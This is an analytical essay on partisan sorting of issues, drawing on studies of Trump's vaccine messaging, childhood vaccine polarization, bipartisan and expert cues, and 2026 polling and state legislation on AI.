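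For *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) recruited 387 unvaccinated Trump voters and showed them a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts about it, or neither. When participants were asked if they would get vaccinated, the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers was 85 percent higher among those who saw Trump than in the control group. If 20 people in the control group had said yes for every 100 who said no, for example, 37 would have said yes for every 100 who said no after seeing Trump. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

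A trial in April 2021, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. The paper attributes the weaker result to timing. By then, half of American adults had been vaccinated, so those who remained were more resistant than participants in 2020 studies, and political argument had hardened their views.

All three studies asked people what they intended to do, but someone can say she will get vaccinated and never make an appointment. Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations instead.

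### A hundred thousand dollars of Trump advertisements

Larsen and colleagues regarded Trump as a counter-stereotypical messenger, someone whose position is unexpected for their party. They edited his television comments into a 27-second advertisement in which he recommended the vaccine to "a lot of people that don't want to get it", many of whom, he said, had voted for him. In October 2021 they paid YouTube to show the advertisement in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from Trump-leaning counties where fewer than half of residents had been vaccinated, and used the remaining counties as a comparison group. The campaign cost just under $100,000 and reached about 6 million people, many of them watching Fox News clips.

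They had good reason to choose Trump. In their surveys of unvaccinated Republicans in August and September, 40 percent had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23 percent for their own doctor and 11 percent for the scientific community. The figure for doctors had been 35 percent in the spring. Part of the drop may have occurred because people who trusted their doctors had probably got vaccinated in the meantime. Still, by that fall, pediatricians and family doctors, who had quietly spread the hepatitis B vaccine, were poor messengers to the Republicans who most needed persuading.

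The advertisement led to about 103 additional vaccinations in the average county that received it, or about 104,000 in total. If that estimate is right, roughly 1 in 58 viewers got vaccinated because of the campaign, at a cost of about $1 per vaccination. A cash payment in Sweden also increased vaccinations, but cost about $24 for each one.

However, the estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to about 257 more. Even with a test that counts only increases as evidence, Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue that this test is fair because an advertisement for vaccination could only help among people who were still unvaccinated. The October 2020 experiment is a reason to doubt this, because Trump's endorsement put many people off, and not all the unvaccinated in 2021 were Republicans.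 The result was also weaker when they looked at vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight.

Larsen and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test a different advertisement. A good film with no politician in it might have worked as well. But very few advertising campaigns have a measurable effect on behavior, and this one was so cheap that even a much smaller effect would have made it worthwhile. The result is promising evidence that an endorsement from a trusted leader can change what some people do.

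The advertisement had its largest effect in counties where Trump had won less than about 69 percent of the vote. There was little sign that it worked in his strongest counties. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people there faced more social pressure not to get vaccinated, which could deter even viewers whom Trump had persuaded.

### The crowd in Cullman

On August 21, 2021, two months before the advertisements ran, Trump spoke to thousands of supporters in Cullman, Alabama. Only 28 percent of people in the county had been vaccinated, compared with 36 percent statewide, according to The Cullman Times' *Trump encourages vaccinations, denounces Afghanistan exit* (2021). "I recommend, take the vaccines," Trump told the crowd. "I did it. It's good."

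Some of the crowd booed. Trump replied "That's all right" and reminded them that they had their freedoms, The Hill's *Supporters at Alabama rally boo Trump* (2021) reported. He then joked that they would be the first to know if the vaccine stopped working.

The episode is weak evidence about Republicans in general, although it became a popular example of voters refusing to follow their leader. People who travel to a rally are unusually committed, and a few hundred can make a lot of noise. The booing was brief, and Mediaite's *Trump Tells Alabama Rally Crowd He Recommends the Covid Vaccine* reported that others cheered and clapped. Nobody knows how many attendees later made a vaccination appointment.

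The booing is more informative about Trump. He had a popular achievement to claim and an audience that adored him, yet he softened his message within seconds. He kept recommending the vaccine but also opposed requirements, so a Republican could agree with everything he said and stay unvaccinated. PolitiFact quotes him telling a Dallas audience that December to "take credit" for the vaccines and saying that nobody should be forced to take one.

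Trump might also have had more influence over vaccination if he had endorsed it before his supporters made up their minds. He was vaccinated in private at the White House in January 2021 and did not publicly urge his supporters to get vaccinated until later that winter. By August, they had spent months hearing doubts about the vaccine from other politicians and from commentators they trusted, and refusing it had become a way to oppose the Biden administration. By contrast, more Republicans had begun wearing masks after he endorsed them in July 2020.

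The evidence from 2021 suggests that leaders can still persuade some people after a position has settled, especially those who are undecided or live where opinion is divided. Leaders seem much less able to win back the supporters most committed to the position, and trying may hurt the leaders themselves. The Danish result on welfare is more hopeful, but the Danish parties changed sides as organizations, while Republican leaders never united behind the vaccine.

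### Did the division reach childhood vaccines?

Before the pandemic, routine childhood vaccines had mostly stayed out of party politics. Kahan noted in 2013 that vaccination rates for measles, whooping cough and polio had been around 90 percent or higher for over a decade, and that fewer than 1 percent of children had received no vaccines. He worried about commentators who treated refusing vaccines as hostility to science, like doubting evolution or climate change. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *The Impact of Ad Hoc Vaccine Risk Communication*, people who read this comparison began to divide over childhood vaccines along the same lines, which suggests that warning the public about a partisan divide could help create it.

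Republicans and Democrats have since diverged on childhood vaccines. In 2019, Pew found that 79 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats thought healthy children should have to be vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella to attend public school. By 2023, support had fallen to 57 percent among Republicans but was 85 percent among Democrats. By late 2025, about half of Republicans supported the requirement. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans said it was "extremely important" for parents to have their children vaccinated.

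At first, many Republicans seem to have objected more to being told what to do than to the vaccines. In Pew's surveys, 88 percent of all Americans said in both 2019 and 2023 that the benefits of the measles vaccine outweighed its risks. This would make sense if anger about COVID-19 vaccine requirements had spread to requirements for older vaccines. But Gallup's later question didn't mention requirements, so Republicans and Democrats probably now disagree about vaccination itself.

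Some of the change may also come from people switching parties. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the best-known critic of vaccines in the United States, sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023 and endorsed Trump in 2024. If many people who shared his doubts also became Republicans, support for vaccines among Republicans would fall even if no longtime Republican changed their mind.

Parents have so far changed their behavior less than their opinions. The share of kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from about 95 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. This decline is still dangerous because measles spreads easily once coverage falls below about 95 percent.

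Since 2025, the federal government has been a source of new cues. Trump made Kennedy his health secretary that February. In June, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the expert committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and appointed replacements. In December, the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. In January 2026, the CDC announced a schedule that recommended vaccinating every child against 11 diseases, down from 17. Hepatitis B was among those removed. Medical groups challenged the changes in court.

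State leaders have taken sides too. Florida's Republican administration announced in September 2025 that it wanted to end all school vaccine requirements, while the Democratic governors of California, Oregon and Washington formed an alliance to issue their own recommendations. *Vaccine communication* describes vaccination as newly and distinctly politicized, with policy decisions and public debate now aligned with partisan identity. The hepatitis B vaccine had avoided politics because experts and health boards made the decisions out of public view. After a politician replaced the experts, decisions made through the same arrangement became a party cue.

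It isn't yet clear how voters will respond. Republicans may follow Kennedy, but Democrats could also react against him by becoming more attached to vaccines, which would widen the partisan gap too. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that Democrats' trust in the CDC fell during 2025, so they may ignore its advice even when it is sound. Republican leaders are not united. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a doctor who had treated patients with hepatitis B, voted to confirm Kennedy but publicly criticized the decision to drop the hepatitis B shot at birth.

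## What has kept issues unsorted or narrowed a partisan gap?

For decades, Republicans and Democrats supported childhood vaccines in similar numbers, but within a few years a gap opened between them. Restoring that agreement now is a different task from protecting it in 2013. A remedy that keeps people from connecting an issue with a party may do little to change the minds of people who have already made the connection and whose leaders often keep reminding them of it.

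### Proposals from both parties or from experts

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read one of two pandemic plans. Both plans included social distancing and lockdowns, but one put public health first and lasted 18 months, while the other put economic recovery first and lasted six. The researchers told each person that the plan came from liberal leaders, conservative leaders, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. People then rated their support for the plan from −3 to +3.

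| Who proposed the plan | Support among liberals | Support among conservatives | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal leaders | 1.05 | 0.66 | +0.39 |
| Conservative leaders | 0.66 | 0.93 | −0.27 |
| Both, or experts | about 1.1 | about 0.9 | about +0.2 |

(The last row is an estimate from the study's overall averages, assuming that equal numbers of people read each version.)

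People rated a plan from their own party's leaders at 1.00 on average and the same plan from the other party's leaders at 0.66. They rated it at 0.93 when leaders of both parties proposed it together and at 0.99 when experts did. Adding the other party's leaders to a plan lowered its rating only slightly, as long as people's own leaders also supported it.

Liberals and conservatives still differed under a joint or expert proposal. The gap was about half as wide as under liberal leaders alone, but only slightly narrower than under conservative leaders alone, when conservatives were the more supportive side. Apart from who proposed them, liberals seem to have liked these restrictions somewhat more, much as left-wing Canadians took the virus more seriously even though Canada's party leaders agreed. Joint proposals can remove the effect of leaders' names on a gap, but differences in people's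 values remain.

The effect of leaders' names also varied by country. Naming conservative rather than liberal leaders changed the gap by 0.63 points overall in the researchers' statistical model, but by 1.13 points in Sweden and only 0.04 in the United Kingdom. The effect in the United States was not significantly larger than the average.

Flores and colleagues questioned 2,463 of the Americans again around the November 2020 election, about sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats rated a plan from Joe Biden and other Democrats at 1.13 and one from Donald Trump and other Republicans at −0.15. Republicans rated the Republican plan at 1.36 and the Democratic plan at −0.05. Plans from both parties or from experts averaged 0.96, compared with 0.49 for plans from one party. That advantage was more than twice as large as in August, so joint support may help a plan most when feelings about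 the parties are strongest. The comparison is rough, though, because the August survey asked about a different subject.

Participants in both experiments were not told of other politicians attacking the joint plan, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. Other tests have been less encouraging. In March 2020, endorsements by both parties of the Centers for Disease Control did not change Americans' views on policy. In the energy experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, news of a consensus between the parties did not weaken party loyalty.

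Even before reading a plan, participants in the seven countries felt warmer toward experts than toward their own side's politicians. In *Dangerous liaisons*, an experiment with 1,131 residents of Lombardy during Italy's first wave of infections, Farjam, Bianchi and colleagues (2021) found that people responded more to concern for others when scientific experts recommended the measures. But experts don't always agree. In *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found that American critical care doctors' beliefs about COVID-19 treatments also varied with their political ideology. Both doctors and the public divided according to which cable news they preferred, and exposure to scientific research did not explain this. If each party can find doctors who agree with it, an expert's endorsement may work like a party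 cue.

### Warning people before doubt reaches them

Opponents of a policy may try to make the experts seem unreliable. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested two defenses against this tactic with 2,484 Americans. Half read about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock, and half about carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite tubes that can turn sunlight into electricity. Some people read nothing more. Others also read a favorable finding from a scientific journal, and some of these were then told that advocates use evidence selectively, making it unclear whether to believe the science.

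A warning, which people read before the doubts, said that scientists agreed about the technology's benefits and that nobody should politicize the question. A correction, which people read after the doubts, said nearly the same thing. The table shows the share of people whose support was above the midpoint of the scale.

| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
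| Scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
| Finding, then doubts | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then finding and doubts | 95% | 95% |
| Finding and doubts, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, after being asked to be even-handed and justify their opinion | 85% | 76% |

Almost the same words produced 95 percent support for fracking when they came first, as a warning, and 20 percent when they came later, as a correction. People who expected to have to justify their opinion paid far more attention to the correction. According to slides from the Society for Risk Analysis (SRA, 2018), the findings were largely the same across the technologies and the separate groups of participants.

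Such large effects are unlikely outside an experiment. Most participants knew almost nothing about either technology, and those who read nothing tended to choose the middle of the scale, which made small movements look large. Bolsen and Druckman say their results may be close to the upper limit for such effects. They measured opinion only once, immediately after participants read the messages.

The experiment's messages also named no Democrats or Republicans, and the results do not show whether a warning narrows a partisan gap. A Republican who has accepted a warning from scientists might still reject it when a Republican senator disagrees.

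Warnings also have drawbacks. The researchers told participants afterwards that the scientific consensus in the warning was debatable, so the warning had persuaded people to ignore criticism that might have been reasonable. Warned participants were also less interested in receiving more information about the technology. Mentioning a political conflict may also spread it, as happened when people read that refusing vaccines was like doubting climate change. A warning that names neither party is probably safer.

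### Misjudging what one's own party thinks

Some people may go along with their party because they think everyone else in it does. Bob Inglis, the Republican who lost his seat in Congress after proposing a carbon tax, described a talk on climate change he gave to a group of Republicans in Utah. He said nobody asked a question because nobody wanted to be shouted down by the loudest person in the room, but people told him privately that something had to be done.

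Van Boven and colleagues found similar misjudgments in their surveys. In 2014, they asked 1,056 Americans about a plan to put a price on carbon emissions. Half read that House Democrats had proposed it and Republicans opposed it, and half read the reverse. Participants rated their own support from −3 to +3, then estimated the average support among Democrats and among Republicans.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
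|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats propose: actual support | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| Democrats propose: estimated support | 1.55 | −0.82 | 2.37 |
| Republicans propose: actual support | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Republicans propose: estimated support | −0.05 | 0.93 | −0.98 |

Participants thought Republicans would clearly oppose a Democratic plan, but Republicans were almost neutral. Participants also thought Democrats would be neutral about a Republican plan, but Democrats supported it. Even Republicans underestimated how strongly other Republicans believed in climate change in a 2016 survey, though by less than Democrats did.

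Politicians may make the same mistake because of who contacts them. Among Republicans, 30 percent were willing to email their representative in support of a Republican plan, but only 22 percent were willing to do so for a Democratic one. A Republican representative would therefore hear less support for the Democratic plan than voters felt.

Van Boven and colleagues argue that correcting these mistakes would weaken party influence. In their statistical model, people's estimates of their own party's support accounted for more than the whole effect of who had proposed the plan. But people who like a policy may assume that others in their party like it too, in which case correcting their estimates would change little. The researchers proposed a correction but did not test one.

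Correcting a misperception did work on another subject, political violence. In a 2022 study, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues told Americans that the other party's supporters were much less willing to use violence than participants had assumed. Participants' own support for violence fell and was still lower about a month later. But accurate figures were reassuring because few people in either party approve of violence. On climate change, accurate figures would also show Republicans that their party is less convinced than the Democrats are. A correction is likely to help only where most of a party's supporters privately agree with the position, so it is better suited to an issue that hasn't yet divided the parties.

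### Conversations that break expectations

People usually expect supporters of their own party to agree with them and supporters of the other party to disagree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues tested what happens when these expectations are wrong (*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 2026). In September 2025, 1,983 American adults each chose a political issue, explained their position and then discussed it with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as either a Democrat or a Republican, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. With an AI, the researchers could change the party without changing the opinion, which is hard to arrange with human volunteers.

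The researchers compared each group with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced people's affective polarization by 11 percent, mostly because they felt warmer toward that party. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 7 percent, but mainly because they felt colder toward their own party. People also saw less disagreement between the parties on the issue, by 19 percent in the first group and 9 percent in the second.

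Participants' own positions did not measurably change, so an ordinary poll would have found the same partisan gap before and after. Nearly all the other effects had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later. The conversations that defied expectations were also less satisfying, and people may choose to avoid them.

One lasting effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party saw a greater distance between their own views and their party's. That could be useful on a new issue, because people follow an endorsement more readily when they think their party is united. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether these participants became less likely to follow later party cues.

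### Genetically modified food and term limits

Experiments are too short to show what keeps an issue unsorted for years, so that evidence has to come from real issues. American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Twenty years later, the Pew Research Center found that 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods. The public and scientists, however, disagreed sharply. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public.

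Low attention doesn't fully explain why Democrats and Republicans kept similar views on GM food. Campaigners put GM labeling measures on the ballot in several states, and companies spent tens of millions of dollars opposing them. In California in 2012, the state Democratic Party endorsed a labeling measure and the state Republican Party opposed it, and voters narrowly rejected it.

But national leaders gave voters no consistent party cue. The Reagan administration set the basic rules for GM products in 1986, and later administrations of both parties kept approving new crops. When Congress passed a national labeling law in 2016, a Kansas Republican and a Michigan Democrat negotiated the Senate bill, and members of both parties voted for and against it.

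Interests in GM crops also cut across party lines. Farmers grow them in both Republican and Democratic states, so leaders of either party who attacked the crops would have angered some of their own voters. These interests may have produced the agreement among leaders, and that agreement may have kept the public from sorting by party, but nobody has tested this sequence directly.

Term limits for members of Congress are a harder case for the party cue explanation, because leaders did take opposite sides. In their 1994 election campaign, House Republicans promised a vote on them. In March 1995, 189 Republicans and 38 Democrats voted for a constitutional amendment to impose them, while 40 Republicans and 163 Democrats voted against it. The amendment won a majority but fell well short of the two-thirds it needed.

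Voters in both parties nevertheless supported term limits for decades afterwards. Gallup found in 2013 that 82 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats would vote for them. In a 2023 Pew survey, 90 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats favored them. The polls used different questions, so the gap may have narrowed less than these figures suggest, but it was modest even in 2013.

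Low attention explains this case better. Republicans now held the majority and had less reason to limit their own careers. In May 1995 the Supreme Court struck down state-imposed term limits for members of Congress. Leaders of both parties soon had little to gain from raising the subject. If the influence of party cues fades without reminders, one dramatic vote would not divide the public for long. People may also have found it easy to judge the idea for themselves, since it is simple and many already distrusted politicians.

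The main conflict of interest over term limits is between politicians and voters, not between Democrats and Republicans. That helped keep the public united, but it also kept Congress from acting, and its members still have no term limits thirty years after the House vote. An issue can stay unsorted because the people with power over it prefer not to discuss it.

### The selection problem

Looking only at what unsorted issues have in common can easily mislead researchers about why they stayed unsorted. Suppose 90 of 100 new issues attract little attention, and one in five becomes partisan, both among those 90 and among the other 10. Of the 80 issues that stay unsorted, 72, or 90 percent, attracted little attention. A researcher who studied only those 80 might conclude that obscurity had protected them. To see the mistake, she would have to look at the 20 issues that became partisan, 90 percent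 of which were also obscure.

Pollsters tend to ask about subjects that people are arguing over and to drop questions that nobody finds interesting. Baldassarri and Gelman could follow 47 issues only because pollsters had kept asking about them. There is little polling data on issues that faded quietly, so researchers may overestimate how often new issues become partisan.

An issue that has stayed unsorted can still become partisan, so declaring success may also be premature. Childhood vaccines would have counted as unsorted in 2013. Health boards and pediatricians probably helped keep them out of politics, but that protection depended on politicians leaving vaccines alone.

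The effect of agreement among leaders is especially hard to assess. Leaders may agree because no powerful group wants a fight or because their voters already agree, and either could keep the public united whatever the leaders said. Comparing similar cases with different outcomes helps, such as the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines, or Canada and the United States during the pandemic. A better study would start with a list of every new issue, for example all the subjects that first came before congressional committees in a given year, and follow each one whether or not it became famous.

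### After leaders have taken opposite sides

Changing who proposes a policy can narrow a partisan gap even after the parties have taken sides. In a 2014 experiment, after years of partisan fighting over carbon pricing, attributing a plan to Republicans instead of Democrats cut the gap between the parties' support from 1.52 points to 0.18. Average support hardly changed, because Democrats liked the plan less when it was attributed to Republicans. People who want broad support more than enthusiastic support from one party might accept that tradeoff. But the Republican sponsors in the experiment were fictional, and real ones are hard to find after a party has punished someone like Inglis.

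A politician can also join a bipartisan group without changing how he votes. Van Boven and colleagues describe how Citizens' Climate Lobby, an advocacy group, worked to recruit members of Congress in pairs, one from each party. By the summer of 2018, the resulting House caucus on climate change had about 40 Republicans. That July, most of them voted for a House resolution condemning carbon taxes as harmful to the economy. Only six House Republicans voted against it.

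When leaders move closer together, how long they stay there matters. *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders?*, an article about the Italian politician Matteo Salvini, cites research that American leaders' messages converged briefly from about April 2020 and that voters' behavior converged too. But the partisan gap in phone and survey data did not close over the following months, so any convergence was probably too brief to have a lasting effect.

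Experts can still help, as the vaccine-sharing experiment suggests, but their advantage may shrink as people associate them with a party. Guisinger and Saunders found that people resisted even nonpartisan experts on issues that already divided the parties' supporters. Detailed information about a policy also reduces the influence of party cues, though few people seek it out. Corrections work better when people have a reason to be accurate, such as having to explain a decision to others, so they may be more useful to a jury or at a local planning meeting than to a television audience.

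The parties can sometimes agree on a smaller measure that their main dispute doesn't cover. In 2022, for example, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases with votes from both parties. Such agreements don't narrow the partisan gap, but they don't require anyone to change their mind about the larger issue.

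## How far is opinion about AI already sorted by party?

Americans' opinions about AI are only partly sorted by party. In polls from October 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranged from 13 to 32 points, depending on the question. By comparison, Gallup found a 62-point gap that year on whether human pollution is the main cause of global warming.

### What Democrats and Republicans say

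Most of the figures below come from two surveys conducted in the same week of October. ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults nationwide, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) breaks down the answers by party. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) polled 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. The last row shows an older Pew result, which a blog reprinted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

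| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose building more data centers for AI | Georgia | 79% | 47% | 32 points |
| High risk that AI will increase economic inequality | National | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | Georgia | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| AI is bad for society | National | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
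| High risk that AI will cause human extinction | National | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| High risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | National | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

Each of the October gaps has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, assuming each survey reached several hundred people from each party. The difference between 13 and 16 points could therefore be chance, but the difference between 13 and 30 is too large for that.

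Majorities of both parties in the national survey also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A share that large probably includes many Republicans.

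Republicans also disagree with one another about AI. They split 51 to 47 on whether it is good or bad for society, and most Georgia Republicans wanted more government regulation of it.

### Why the gaps differ so much

Democrats and Republicans differed by 30 points over inequality and by 13 points over losing the ability to make decisions. The same people answered both questions in the same week, so the difference between the two gaps must come from the subject of the question. Democrats tend to worry more about economic inequality whatever its cause, so a question about AI and inequality partly measures opinions that people held before they had heard of ChatGPT. Neither party has a long-standing position on whether people can think for themselves.

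Questions about remedies also vary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government was doing too little about AI and found almost no gap between the parties. People can agree that it is doing too little while wanting it to do different things, such as restrict companies, protect children or compete with China. In the Georgia survey, respondents chose between government and self-regulation by companies. President Trump had endorsed self-regulation eight days before that survey began, so Republicans who chose government were disagreeing with him, though they may not have known it.

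Some Republicans may support data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, but not want one nearby. Only 47 percent of Georgia Republicans opposed building more of them. But most Republicans who voted in November opposed a new one in their own area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Polls also differ in whom they count as partisans and whom they survey. Pew includes independents who lean toward a party among that party's supporters, while ABC reports independents separately. The Georgia survey left out unlikely voters, who tend to follow politics less and so know less about where the parties stand. Excluding leaners and surveying only likely voters would both tend to widen the October gaps.

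The gap between the parties may depend most on when the poll was taken. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI concerned them more than it excited them. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the parties were equally likely to say so. In October 2026, Democrats were 16 points more likely to call AI bad for society. Some of this last change may come from the wording, because Pew and Ipsos asked different questions. But the shift is consistent with opinion about the budget deficit and Ebola, which worried people more when the other party held the presidency. If the same thing is happening with AI, some of the gap could reverse under a Democratic president.

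### Neither party owns the issue

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when the public believes it handles that issue better than the other party. In the October survey, Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on thirteen subjects. On AI, 26 percent chose the Democrats, 19 percent the Republicans and 6 percent both equally. Another 49 percent trusted neither, a larger share than on any other subject. The next largest was 41 percent, on reducing corruption in government.

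Voters seem more partisan when a question makes them choose between the parties. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51 percent said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said the Republicans would. Among Republicans, 84 percent chose their own party. Many of them would probably have said "neither" if the poll had offered it. In an NBC News survey that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, about a third of voters said "neither" and another 24 percent saw little difference between the parties on AI.

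These answers suggest that people have weak party loyalties on AI but will fall back on their party if pressed. Party leaders can still claim the issue, and a campaign that presents AI as a choice between Democrats and Republicans could make opinions more partisan, as the forced choice did in the Fox poll.

### Four partisan triggers

State legislators had to vote on AI before most of their voters had thought about it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what makes politicians fall back on their party's usual position when they face a new issue. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws on AI between 2019 and 2022.

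Jacobson and her coauthors describe four possible triggers: how the problem is defined, the policy tool, the groups that take part in the debate, and the existing policy area a bill seems to belong to. The laws they studied divided the parties to very different degrees.

| Law | What it did | Main problem in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Secrecy, after supporters dropped a demand about bias | Unanimous |
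| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews | Privacy and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that use AI in hiring report applicants' race and ethnicity | Racial bias | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their own pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Racial discrimination | Party-line |
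| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Several risks, including discrimination | Some Republicans supported it |

Idaho's law on the software that courts use to help decide whether a defendant should go free before trial shows how the definition of a problem can change a vote. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that the software discriminated, and a lawyer for Idaho's defense attorneys called the bill a "solution in search of a problem." The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasized that nobody outside the companies that made the software could see how much weight it gave to each fact about a defendant. The bill had barely survived its committee, but it passed unanimously after the bias requirement was removed.

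In Illinois, legislators' support also depended on the policy tool. Members of both parties accepted a duty to inform applicants, but two years later some Republicans thought a duty to report data was too burdensome, even though the law had no penalties. In the survey, 67 percent of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 8 percent wanted industry to regulate itself.

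The two Colorado debates had very different witnesses. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. This was a familiar kind of dispute, and the parties took their usual sides. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from an industry association and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Police and other users did not all take the same side. Some Republicans who had spoken out against the insurance bill voted for this one.

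Businesses sometimes gave Republicans a reason to regulate. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped write Idaho's bill and testified for it. If courts used software to release more defendants without bail, these companies would lose business. Established industries like this one often had more lobbying experience than the new AI companies.

The last trigger, policy area, is the clearest in the survey. The table shows the share of legislators who thought the risks of each use of AI outweighed its benefits.

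| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Police work | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 points |

The widest gaps were over defense and policing, where the parties already disagreed. This supports the idea that a new issue can take on the existing divisions of a familiar domain, even without a new party cue. The 2026 public polls show the same pattern with inequality.

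Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so any gap between the parties in this survey has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. The gaps on weapons and policing exceed that margin, but agreement on other questions is less certain. For example, the parties' legislators did not differ significantly on whether to start regulating AI immediately, but a survey this small could easily miss a gap of 10 points. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

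It is also hard to say which trigger mattered most, because Colorado's two bills differed in all four respects. The stricter one, a facial recognition law that stopped public agencies from buying a product, won more Republican votes than the insurance law, which required only testing and reporting, with no enforcement. Republicans may object less to limits on government agencies than to limits on private companies. This would also help explain Idaho's unanimous vote, but not the bipartisan support for Illinois's first law.

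### Choosing a calmer policy area

A new issue can often fit into several existing policy areas, which political scientists call subsystems. Each has its own interest groups, experts and usual arguments. Jacobson and her coauthors call placing a new issue in the area with the best chance of success "subsystem shopping". That area is often one where the parties are less opposed. Subsystem shopping resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners look for a friendlier institution, such as a court instead of a legislature, but it changes what a bill seems to be about, even if the same legislature votes on it.

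In Colorado, facial recognition could have become another dispute about crime, but the bill's supporters also made it about education by covering schools as well as police. Some legislators who had opposed a bill in Idaho became interested after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program. They could now see the bill as a response to the government's careless use of technology rather than a position on bail reform.

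The approach can require concessions, as in Idaho, where legislators agreed on access to the software's workings only after dropping the requirement that the software be unbiased. A campaigner who mainly wanted to prevent discrimination might reasonably have preferred a partisan fight.

Jacobson and colleagues think that openings for bipartisan laws have narrowed since 2022 because AI has become tied to issues on which each party has a settled position, and because AI companies have learned to coordinate their lobbying better. They also point to legislators' move from mild requirements to stronger ones, which exposed an existing disagreement. Republicans may have accepted notification rules because these implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring or made stricter rules less likely. Democrats may have voted for the same rules as a first step toward stricter ones.

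This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the survey and the laws because they end in 2022. Most of the evidence since then comes from public events. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities instead of its safety.

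### The cues voters now hear

Trump has given the clearest party cue on AI. He has called warnings about it a "hoax," as ABC News reports, and in September 2026 he announced that leading AI companies had signed an agreement to police themselves. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But he has since created a federal "Super Intelligence Force," which suggests he thinks the technology needs some attention. His messages about COVID-19 were similarly mixed in early 2020.

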